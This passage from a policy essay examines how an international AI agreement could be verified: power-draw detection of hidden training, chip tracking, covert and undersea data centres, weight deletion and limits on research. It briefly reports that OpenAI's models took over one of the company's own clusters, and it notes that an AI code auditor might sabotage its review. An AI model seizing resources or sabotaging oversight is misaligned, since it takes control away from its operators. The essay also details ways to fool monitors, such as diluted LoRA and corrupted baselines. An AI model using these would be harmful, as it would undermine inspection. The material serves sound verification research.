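A commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that re-running a computation exactly would be much harder than it sounds. AI chips round their results, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. To get the same answer twice, an operator must control all the software involved, and a single update could change the answer. The commenter feared that monitored chips would become so slow and awkward that even honest developers would move their work elsewhere.

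Cankaya replied that common software for serving models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers want this because it makes training more stable. The operator has to record the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. The critic accepted this for serving models, but not for training.

Inspectors can check a training run by sampling if the operator saves the weights at regular intervals and hashes them. They start from one saved copy, re-run the training data that came next and see whether they arrive at the following copy. They need the saved copy because every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so they can't repeat a step on its own. The critic went too far in concluding from this that no check by sampling could be done with little computation.

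The computing time needed is a more serious objection. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips and saves 1,000 copies at regular intervals, about two hours apart. On a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, re-running one interval would take nine days, and re-running ten would take as long as the original training. If the developer had misreported a tenth of the intervals, ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might design code or data to pass such partial checks. Cankaya suggests checking the ordinary use of models first, and relying on tests of finished models until inspectors can check training.

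Two commenters also objected that the system would produce too many false alarms. It would use AI software to judge whether a conversation broke a rule, for instance by helping someone commit fraud, and such software makes mistakes. A cheat could keep its violations rare enough to resemble those mistakes and wait for inspectors to start ignoring alarms. Cankaya's draft acknowledges that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating. It says the two sides would need to agree on a procedure for investigating, but does not supply one.

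This objection is strongest against rules on what people may use a model for. One commenter contrasted such rules with a fixed limit on FLOP or a list of permitted models. If only registered models may run, inspectors can re-run a request with the registered weights and check whether the reply matches. Hardware faults would still cause some mismatches, but inspectors could rule out many of these by repeating the calculation. Negotiators who want reliable verification therefore have good reason to limit training and models first and leave judgements about individual conversations for later.

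Another commenter pointed out that the AI itself might cheat. A government may obey the rules because it fears being caught, but a model acting against its operator might not care. This stopped being a remote concern in July, when OpenAI's models took over one of the company's own clusters. The records could still help an honest operator notice the model's activity if it left a mismatch.

### Tests of power monitoring in 2026

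*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested whether software that recognises training can still do so when someone deliberately disguises it. Several researchers have since tried to test this.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, memory use and power. Taking them once a second did not measurably slow the chips, whereas monitoring with a debugging tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to a program's running time. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones.

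In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly when it updates the weights.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one power meter could monitor a whole data centre, since a probe on every chip would be expensive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results. The paper's software follows this rhythm in the building's power use, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. Kimpson and colleagues tested it only on simulated data.

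In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU during permitted work and used software to flag anything that looked different. Inspectors using this method would not need to predict how an operator might disguise training.

| Test | Main result | Against the most successful disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
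| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or 98–100% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated building meter | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | As few as 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs over a day |
| Kimpson, probe on one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second periods detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

Diluted LoRA was the most effective disguise on single chips. In it, the operator trains only a small set of added weights and spends most of the time running the model normally. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip that remains. Kimpson did not test this disguise, so his better figures do not show that his method would catch it.

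Disguising a training run also takes more time and compute. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would stretch a 90-day run to between 125 and 290 days. To hide training from the building meter, an operator had to vary the work in each step so much that reaching the same result took 93 to 267 per cent more compute. Both estimates come from small models, but if they hold for large ones, inspectors would gain months to find other evidence.

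False alarms could still overwhelm inspectors. At the 1 per cent rate that Kimpson and colleagues used for five-minute periods, one honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day. Judging a whole day at once reduces the rate to 0.1 per cent of days, or one false alarm every ten days across 100 data centres. Kimpson's probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, only about half an hour of which was spent serving a model. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 had such a probe and the same rate applied, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

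An operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the monitor's alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of disguised training entirely, while raising no extra alarms. It still recognised undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

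None of the three power studies used a real cluster training a frontier model. An operator might also install batteries large enough to smooth out a building's power use, which would erase the rhythm.

### How much computing a power meter could miss

A meter might instead help inspectors account for chip time, since every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much an operator could hide from a perfect meter. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the limit is:

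hidden work = declared work × uncertainty in its energy cost ÷ lowest energy cost of hidden work

Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and inspectors know only that each unit uses between 1 and 1.5 joules. They have to accept a total of up to 150 joules. If the declared work uses only 100 joules, the operator can use the other 50 for hidden work. It can do another 100 units if it uses less precise numbers, at half a joule per unit, and if the chips have enough free time.

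From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated that a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips work faster with less precise numbers. It is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the energy use of the declared work could still hide at least 41 per cent.

The limit fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage. On 5.9 per cent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at full speed, a hidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 2.7 years, but one of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only two days. Power accounting could therefore help enforce a cap on frontier-scale runs, but it is much too coarse to enforce the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

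### Limiting training while customers are served

The simplest way to check a limit on training is to keep training and ordinary use on separate chips. Cankaya's design divides the chips that serve customers into groups of a few hundred, with monitored links as the only way in or out. A group of 300 H100s working alone would need more than three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. To train faster, several groups would have to exchange their results, which would be easy to notice because a full update to a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, while a thousand-word reply takes up several kilobytes.

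The operator would declare the permitted training separately, and inspectors would re-run parts of it and add up the FLOP. If a run spanned several data centres, inspectors could randomly sample the traffic between them. This arrangement would weaken if researchers learned to train models with very little communication, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts such research.

Reinforcement learning, the later part of training in which a model practises tasks, can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because most of the computing may go into running the model on practice attempts. To an inspector, a chip running a model on programming problems for practice looks like one running it on the same problems for customers. Re-running the attempts would only confirm that an approved model produced them.

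The pattern also resembles diluted LoRA, with long stretches of ordinary use and short updates. The building meter might do even worse, because it relies on a steady rhythm of about one step a second. Cankaya lists as an open question how much hidden reinforcement learning would be enough to matter.

It also makes a FLOP limit ambiguous. Suppose a developer uses 80 per cent of its compute on attempts and 20 per cent on updating the weights. If the treaty counts only the updates, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP allows 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Counting the attempts closes this gap, but an operator could label them as customer requests, save the results and use them for training later. Companies have ordinary reasons to save conversations, so an archive would be weak evidence that an operator had done this.

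Inspectors could watch for changes to the model instead. Reinforcement learning works best when the model makes each new round of attempts with updated weights, so the developer has to keep sending new weights to the chips that run it. A treaty could require operators to register each new version before those chips may load it. The rule would barely affect a company that updates its product once a month, but a developer changing the weights every few minutes during training would either fill the register with new versions or fail the re-runs. The developer could avoid this by collecting a very large number of attempts from one fixed version, but the model would learn less from each attempt.

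## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

Monitors in declared data centres cannot detect chips that a country keeps somewhere else. Inspectors can look for those chips by accounting for every chip that leaves the factories or by searching for the buildings that house them. MIRI recommends concentrating on chips, because many data centres do no AI training and the supply chain is easier to secure. But millions of chips will already have left the factories by the time an agreement begins, so inspectors would probably need to do both.

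### Accounting for every chip

The sum works like the one that inspectors used for South Africa's uranium:

chips made = chips declared + chips destroyed + chips unaccounted for

The total on the left is easier to work out because so few companies make the components. TSMC, the main maker of advanced logic chips, also dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare these companies' records, since each model of AI chip uses a known amount of memory.

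Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's ownership data to see how much of the existing stock investigators could trace. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. The data cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips:

| Owner | Chips |
|---|---|
| Company that Epoch AI could identify | 15.7 million |
| China, without a named company | 1.12 million |
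| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since nobody can hide more chips than are missing. It is far above the 40,000 or so H100s that would be enough for a frontier training run within a year. Many of the missing chips probably belong to small companies and universities with nothing to hide, but the count does not distinguish these from a covert project's chips.

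The ceiling also assumes that owners will declare the chips that investigators have traced to them, but investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified data centres that house only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million, though it looked only for large sites. A well-known company could move some of its chips to an undeclared building without changing the ownership figures. The production total must also be accurate, because an error of 1 per cent comes to 202,000 chips.

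Chips made after an agreement starts are easier to account for. Inspectors could follow each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared building. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory able to make frontier chips. If the tracking worked, governments would only have to find chips hidden before the agreement began, and this stock would not grow.

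Chips could also help report their own location. Several servers send a signal to a chip, and the delay before each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. However, MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and use it to fake the replies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that governments could reuse checks on chip exports for a later AI agreement. Such checks only detect violations, so somebody would still have to investigate each one and act on it.

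### Smuggling and Chinese production

Smuggling despite American export controls shows how hard it is to track chips. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggling left no public evidence.

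The median also implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in all. Abecassis and colleagues counted only 231,000, using data on known AI supercomputers. If negotiators had taken that count as China's baseline, they could have missed almost nine-tenths of its chips.

The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips. Their owners conceal them from American investigators and might declare them under an agreement, particularly if Washington promised not to punish the buyers. The Chinese military would have stronger reasons for secrecy. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, cites a New York Times report that the military sought advanced Nvidia chips before and after the United States restricted them. The military reportedly wanted them for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games, and kept buying them even as it used more Huawei processors.

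A manufacturer can also count its products correctly without knowing who ends up with them. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors) from TSMC. Huawei also stockpiled a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory after American plans to restrict it leaked nearly six months early. With stockpiles like these, a company could keep assembling processors after an agreement began, without any new deliveries for inspectors to notice.

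China's own factories make chips that do not appear in any export record. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that American-led controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were limiting Chinese developers' compute despite strong state support. Even so, Huawei's projected output for 2026 would be too large to ignore, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's by computing power. If Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, Huawei would make 400,000, ten times the 40,000 that could complete a frontier training run in a year.

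American inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories, and China would want similar access to the factories that supply American companies. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the tracking is technically feasible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the harder problem.

### Searching for the buildings

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates search methods that need the suspected country's cooperation from those that a rival can use with little or no access. Satellites can photograph a building without anyone's permission. Aircraft give a closer view but need access to the country's airspace, and electricity records have to come from the power company.

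A large data centre is hard to hide partly because it uses a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The chips alone use about 70 megawatts, and estimates nearer 150 assume that servers and networking use more.

Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants with power needs similar to those of large data centres. They doubt that any large data centre now gets its power through buried lines. But a state could generate the power on site. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce over a hundred megawatts of electricity, so a covert supply on this scale may be possible.

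Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and its cooling equipment often distinguishes it from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which stand out beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

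A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten rate the main physical methods for finding sites of four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. Where the table gives two ratings, the second applies if the operator conceals the site.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
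|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works / partly works | Works / fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works / partly works | Works / fails | Partly works / fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | Works / partly works | Partly works / fails | Partly works / fails | Fails |

The satellite ratings rely heavily on one small test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods that are not public. They are also very uncertain about what concealment could achieve.

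Satellites can detect a site by its power and cooling, but what matters for the agreement is how much computing the site can do. Scher and Thiergart report that the amount of computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After five years, 10 megawatts could therefore run the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and a satellite might miss a site with ten times the computing capacity of the largest it would miss today.

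Electricity records turn up too many candidate sites. Estimates of the number of data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can have the same steady demand. A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of roughly that size.

Intercepting communications is also of limited use, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground, but only if they are placed near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country.

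### Documents and informants

Investigators can look for signs of a hidden site in sales records, company documents and building permits. They can also watch where AI researchers take jobs. If a chiller order has no obvious customer, or a group of engineers suddenly stops publishing, analysts might use that clue to decide where to point a satellite, though it would not prove much.

Small sites leave fewer traces of this kind because they buy less and employ fewer people. Suppose each employee independently has a 0.3 per cent chance of exposing the project in a given year. The chance that at least one of them will do so that year is 78 per cent with 500 employees and 14 per cent with 50. A government could reduce this risk by choosing loyal staff and punishing leaks, while other governments could increase it by offering whistleblowers money and asylum.

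Human sources include spies, whistleblowers, interviews and accidental leaks, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could have such methods ready within a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that human sources will become more important. It also predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but fill analysts' information with disinformation and noise. Officials who receive a suspicious photograph or invoice may then want to ask someone who has been inside the building.

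An informant can tell inspectors where to look, but they may still have trouble getting in, as they did in Syria, where they waited a long time for access.

### Data centres under the sea

A data centre on the seabed would have no visible roof, cooling tower or overhead power line. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could use such a data centre to train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

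Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft sank a module with 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and recovered it two years later. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft has since ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan. A frontier cluster would be far larger, with perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 megawatts each. No independently verified underwater pod has reached 2 megawatts.

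Repairs would be a much bigger obstacle than power or cooling. Submarine cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts such a cluster would need, and the sea would cool it. But when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half-hour.

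Some of these faults require a technician to unplug a component or clean a fibre connection. The operator of an underwater data centre would have to install many spare chips and connections or keep raising pods for repair. Teague and colleagues think a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost could manage this, but it would lose a lot of time.

A rival would struggle to find the cluster once it was running. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse the heat before it raised the surface temperature by more than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. Thermal satellites would probably help only in very shallow or calm water.

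The pods' transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz. By a rough estimate, an underwater microphone could pick up this hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, so the microphone would probably have to be inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce similar sounds, so investigators would need sonar to confirm the source.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those could install the large power cables. Radar satellites can follow these ships even if their crews switch off the transponders that report their position. The closest existing skill to making the pods is building full-sized submarines. Only 14 to 17 countries can do that, and analysts can watch their shipyards. Later repairs would bring ships back to the same place. But a state could avoid most of this scrutiny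 by finishing construction before monitoring began.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would probably do better to build a data centre on land than on the seabed. One in a mine would be much easier to repair. An ordinary industrial building would be even easier to hide during construction, because its deliveries and workers would not look unusual. Finished sites on land may be easier to detect than one on the seabed, but the difficulty of hiding underwater construction probably outweighs this. Inspectors with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on factories, warehouses and mines, while monitoring the few ships that can lay undersea cables.

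### How much a search can prove

Inspectors would normally combine several methods. Suppose satellites, electricity records and informants each had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a particular site. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 87.5 per cent.

In practice, methods often fail for the same reason. A data centre inside a working factory may look ordinary both in a satellite photograph and in the power company's records. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the operator has hidden the site well enough to defeat all three methods. Otherwise, each method has an independent 62.5 per cent chance of finding it, which keeps its overall success rate at 50 per cent. The combined chance is then:

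0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) ≈ 76 per cent

If the methods always succeeded or failed together, using all three would be no better than using one. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, which is reasonable for a site that nobody is trying to hide. But a government that knows about both methods will look for a site that neither would detect.

A search that finds nothing should reduce suspicion, though not to zero. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden data centre, and a search would find one 80 per cent of the time. The search could find nothing because there is no site, which has a probability of 0.8, or because it missed one, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After a clean search, the remaining suspicion is:

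0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.80) ≈ 5 per cent

| Chance that the search would find a site | Suspicion falls from 20% to | Suspicion falls from 60% to |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 51% |
| 80% | 5% | 23% |
| 95% | 1% | 7% |

The result depends as much on the initial suspicion as on the quality of the search. So two governments could accept the same inspection report and still disagree about whether to act, as governments did over Iraq in 2003. A second search would help only if it could find what the first had missed. If it were equally good and completely independent of the first, it would lower the 5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

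These calculations need to specify the size of the site. An 80 per cent chance of detection may be realistic for a site with 100,000 chips, but for one with 1,000 chips the first row is closer to what satellites and aircraft could achieve. A search that finds nothing might therefore be good evidence that a rival has no huge hidden data centre, but hardly any evidence that it has no small one.

### Could a covert project keep pace?

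Plan A does not expect governments to find every hidden chip. It estimates that China, if it began preparing a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently.

*AI 2040* has a supplement on covert projects, and the authors' case runs roughly as follows:

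1. In the scenario's covert branch, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research.
2. The open projects therefore have about 200 times as much compute for research.
3. Compute is a key driver of progress, so the covert project falls far behind.
4. The longer it takes, the more chances others have to discover it.

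The covert project would win only if it stayed hidden and advanced quickly enough. AI Futures Project puts the chance of it doing both at less than 10 per cent in the scenario and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

The argument is fairly strong while the open projects are growing, but not during the plan's first pause, when 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The estimate of less than 10 per cent is also for the chance of winning, and a country might cheat for other reasons. One reader of the project's blog objected that China would gain by slowing America down, even if its own secret project failed.

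Better methods would help a hidden project too. Some of its chips would wear out while it waited for them, but not fast enough to cancel the gain. If only 40 per cent still worked after three years, and the compute needed fell threefold a year, they could do almost 11 times as much as the full set could at the start:

0.4 × 3³ = 10.8

Plan A's restrictions on new methods are partly meant to prevent this. In the discussion after AI Futures Project announced the plan, one critic argued that researchers would probably still find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted penalties for spreading discoveries, and Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the method and could use it secretly. If such a method exists, a 200-fold advantage in chips may not provide much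 protection.

Spreading a training run across many buildings could also make it harder to find. MIRI warns that monitoring only large data centres would encourage cheats to do this. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would have as much compute as one site with 100,000, but satellites would probably miss all of the smaller sites.

The cheat would also need to staff a hundred buildings and send data between them that would otherwise stay inside one. If each site had an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the chance of at least one being found that year would be 63 per cent. That site would hold only a hundredth of the chips, but its staff and documents might lead inspectors to the rest. Spreading the chips out would therefore hide them well from satellites but give little protection against informants.

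In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten say that a pause seems enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents and nobody actively hides the chips. The limit in the MIRI draft is too low for this, since a single site with 1,000 H100s could reach it in about a month. To enforce such a low limit, governments would have to rely mainly on tracking where chips go, starting before the agreement.

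*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists two technologies that AI Futures Project wants to speed up: lie detectors, and AI auditors that could inspect secret work without revealing it. By 2040 in the scenario, such tools have made the parties very confident that no covert project exists. Nobody has yet shown that either would work against a government determined to deceive its inspectors.

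## What remains after a cut: model weights, methods and people

A country that has given up most of its chips still has the weights of its best models, the methods its developers used to train them, and the people who could improve on both. None of these needs a large building, so satellite images and electricity records are little help in finding them.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight takes up a terabyte, about the size *The Closing Window* gives for the leading published models, so a copy is easy to hide.

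Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer has hidden a second copy of a model's weights, and then watches the developer wipe a drive. A cheating developer would be just as willing to wipe that drive as an honest one, so the chance of a hidden copy is still 40 per cent. It would still be 40 per cent if the inspector watched a hundred more drives being wiped.

Even an honest developer could struggle to account for every copy of a model's weights. Frontier training spreads many copies across different chips, and engineers save intermediate versions throughout. Complete logs would not rule out other copies, because someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals, such as a chip's power use. Reconstruction is much easier for the developer, who owns the hardware, than for an outside thief. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

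A promise to delete a model still has some value. Customers and most employees lose access to the model, and anyone who later sees it running will know they have seen a breach. But negotiators who fear a particular kind of model would get far more assurance from preventing the training run than from deleting the model afterward.

For future models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights in a few buildings from the moment training starts. The other side would have to be able to check the security, which would need to prevent the developer's own staff, as well as foreign spies, from taking the weights. Developing security that could resist the most capable states might take many years, and it would not contain copies already outside those buildings.

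### What inspectors can check instead

A hidden model is useful only when it runs, which takes chips. Holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 H100s, and 16 would leave some working memory. A cheat could therefore run the model on the largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside declared buildings.

How much work the model could do there is a separate question. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. Suppose each task needs 50 tokens a second and each chip achieves 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

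tasks at once = chips × 2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (50 × 2 × weights used)

Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so the table includes a model that uses a tenth of them.

| H100s | Tasks at once, using all the weights | Tasks at once, using a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 320 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

These figures are optimistic, since long tasks take up more memory. Even so, a cheat who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 assistants working around the clock would need between 500 and 5,000 chips. In declared data centres, inspectors could detect this by re-running samples of the work with the registered weights. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would draw only about 5 megawatts, so satellites would probably miss it.

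Inspectors can therefore get good evidence that no large declared cluster is running a banned model. To show that nobody is running it, they would have to monitor every cluster that could hold it, including those with 16 chips or fewer. *The Closing Window* warns that containing a dangerous model in this way may be prohibitively difficult.

### Public weights as a floor

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and no government can recall the copies. A cut therefore cannot make the best available model worse than the best one already published. It can still reduce how many copies people run, since that depends on chips.

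The open-weight models that would remain after a cut are close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap on its general capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind in hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from February, and on longer simulated attacks about as well as one from November 2025. That is a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in the institute's earlier tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged the same model "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks.

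The latest measurement in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from 16 October, puts the successor model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in this field. That lag gives network defenders little protection. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

These gaps matter for the timing of a cut. Suppose two governments negotiate for a year while developers keep publishing models, and the general gap stays at four months. When the governments sign, the floor will be where the frontier stood eight months into the talks, well above today's best closed model. If they had stopped the publication of stronger models when the talks began, the floor would still be where the frontier stood four months before the talks.

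A halt to publication is therefore a sensible first step, and it is unusually easy to verify because anyone can see a published model. But Z.ai made both of the models in these tests, so a halt would weigh heavily on Chinese developers while American companies kept selling access to closed models. Beijing would probably want an American concession at the same time.

Some people also defend openness on safety grounds. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pairs his argument with a critic's reply that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly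 does not cover open ones.

The capabilities that remain after a cut also become able to run on cheaper machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier models within a year. That pace might slow under an agreement, but only if researchers stopped finding better methods.

### What a research limit would cover

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a limit on research. Scher deliberately leaves open exactly what they should forbid, but uses the MIRI draft, of which he was lead author, as his example. The draft would limit research into better models, better chips and distributed training runs, banning some of it and allowing some under monitoring. OpenAI, for instance, could keep serving its existing models but could not try to make better ones.

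The likely violators differ widely. A government might run a secret project with its own data centres and professional security. An established company might gradually exceed the limits while otherwise obeying the law. A few academics might continue their research out of conviction, with little money and a small chance of finding something important.

### Why research is harder to detect than a weapons programme

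A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium and the plants to produce it. The only substantial physical inputs to AI research are chips and data centres, and Scher points out that research needs relatively few of them. Eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations that Barnett studied. Each of these took up to around 10²¹ FLOP, or about four days on that hardware.

An experiment of that size falls below every compute threshold in the MIRI draft, and the cluster is half the maximum size that owners may keep outside declared buildings. Only the research ban would make the work illegal, and chip monitoring would not reveal it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

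Inspectors have other advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert project would eventually need more chips. Also, few people can advance the frontier. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, though the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted.

Most people and companies obey the law, too. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, and calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce the annual gain from better methods from threefold to about 12 per cent. Those gains would then take 21 years, instead of two, to make a fixed cap on training a tenth as effective. A ban that some people broke could therefore still be very useful. But the people who carried on might be unusually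 able, and AI systems could replace some of those who stopped.

That last possibility links the research problem to the deletion problem. A secret project has so far needed both experts and chips. Once a model can do most of the research itself, anyone with a hidden copy and some unmonitored chips can run such a project without the experts, who are the most likely to reveal it.

### The measures on offer

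Scher lists 28 measures and ranks them within four groups, using an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

| Purpose | Measures | Ranked highest | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, then intelligence on known high-risk targets | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Watching declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, then resident auditors | Proving that the review covers all the code |
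| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Undeclared chips escape it |
| Stopping the spread of models, methods and data | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Defining and measuring that ability |

Reviewing training runs is the cleverest of these measures. A covert team might use a small hidden cluster to invent a better method, but to get the full benefit it would want to train a large model, and the largest clusters are monitored. Inspectors there would check that the code used only methods that were already known or had no bearing on frontier AI. They could not stop the team from inventing the method, but they could stop it from using the method on those clusters.

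Code review would work in a similar way inside companies. An AI model would read their code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected breaches, so foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could deceive the model and that it was not sabotaging the process.

Training data is harder to review. Better data has produced a large part of recent progress, so a rule that covered only code would miss much of it. Inspectors might limit the amount of AI-generated text, but they would first need reliable proof of which data a developer had used. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to verify a rule on 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computation.

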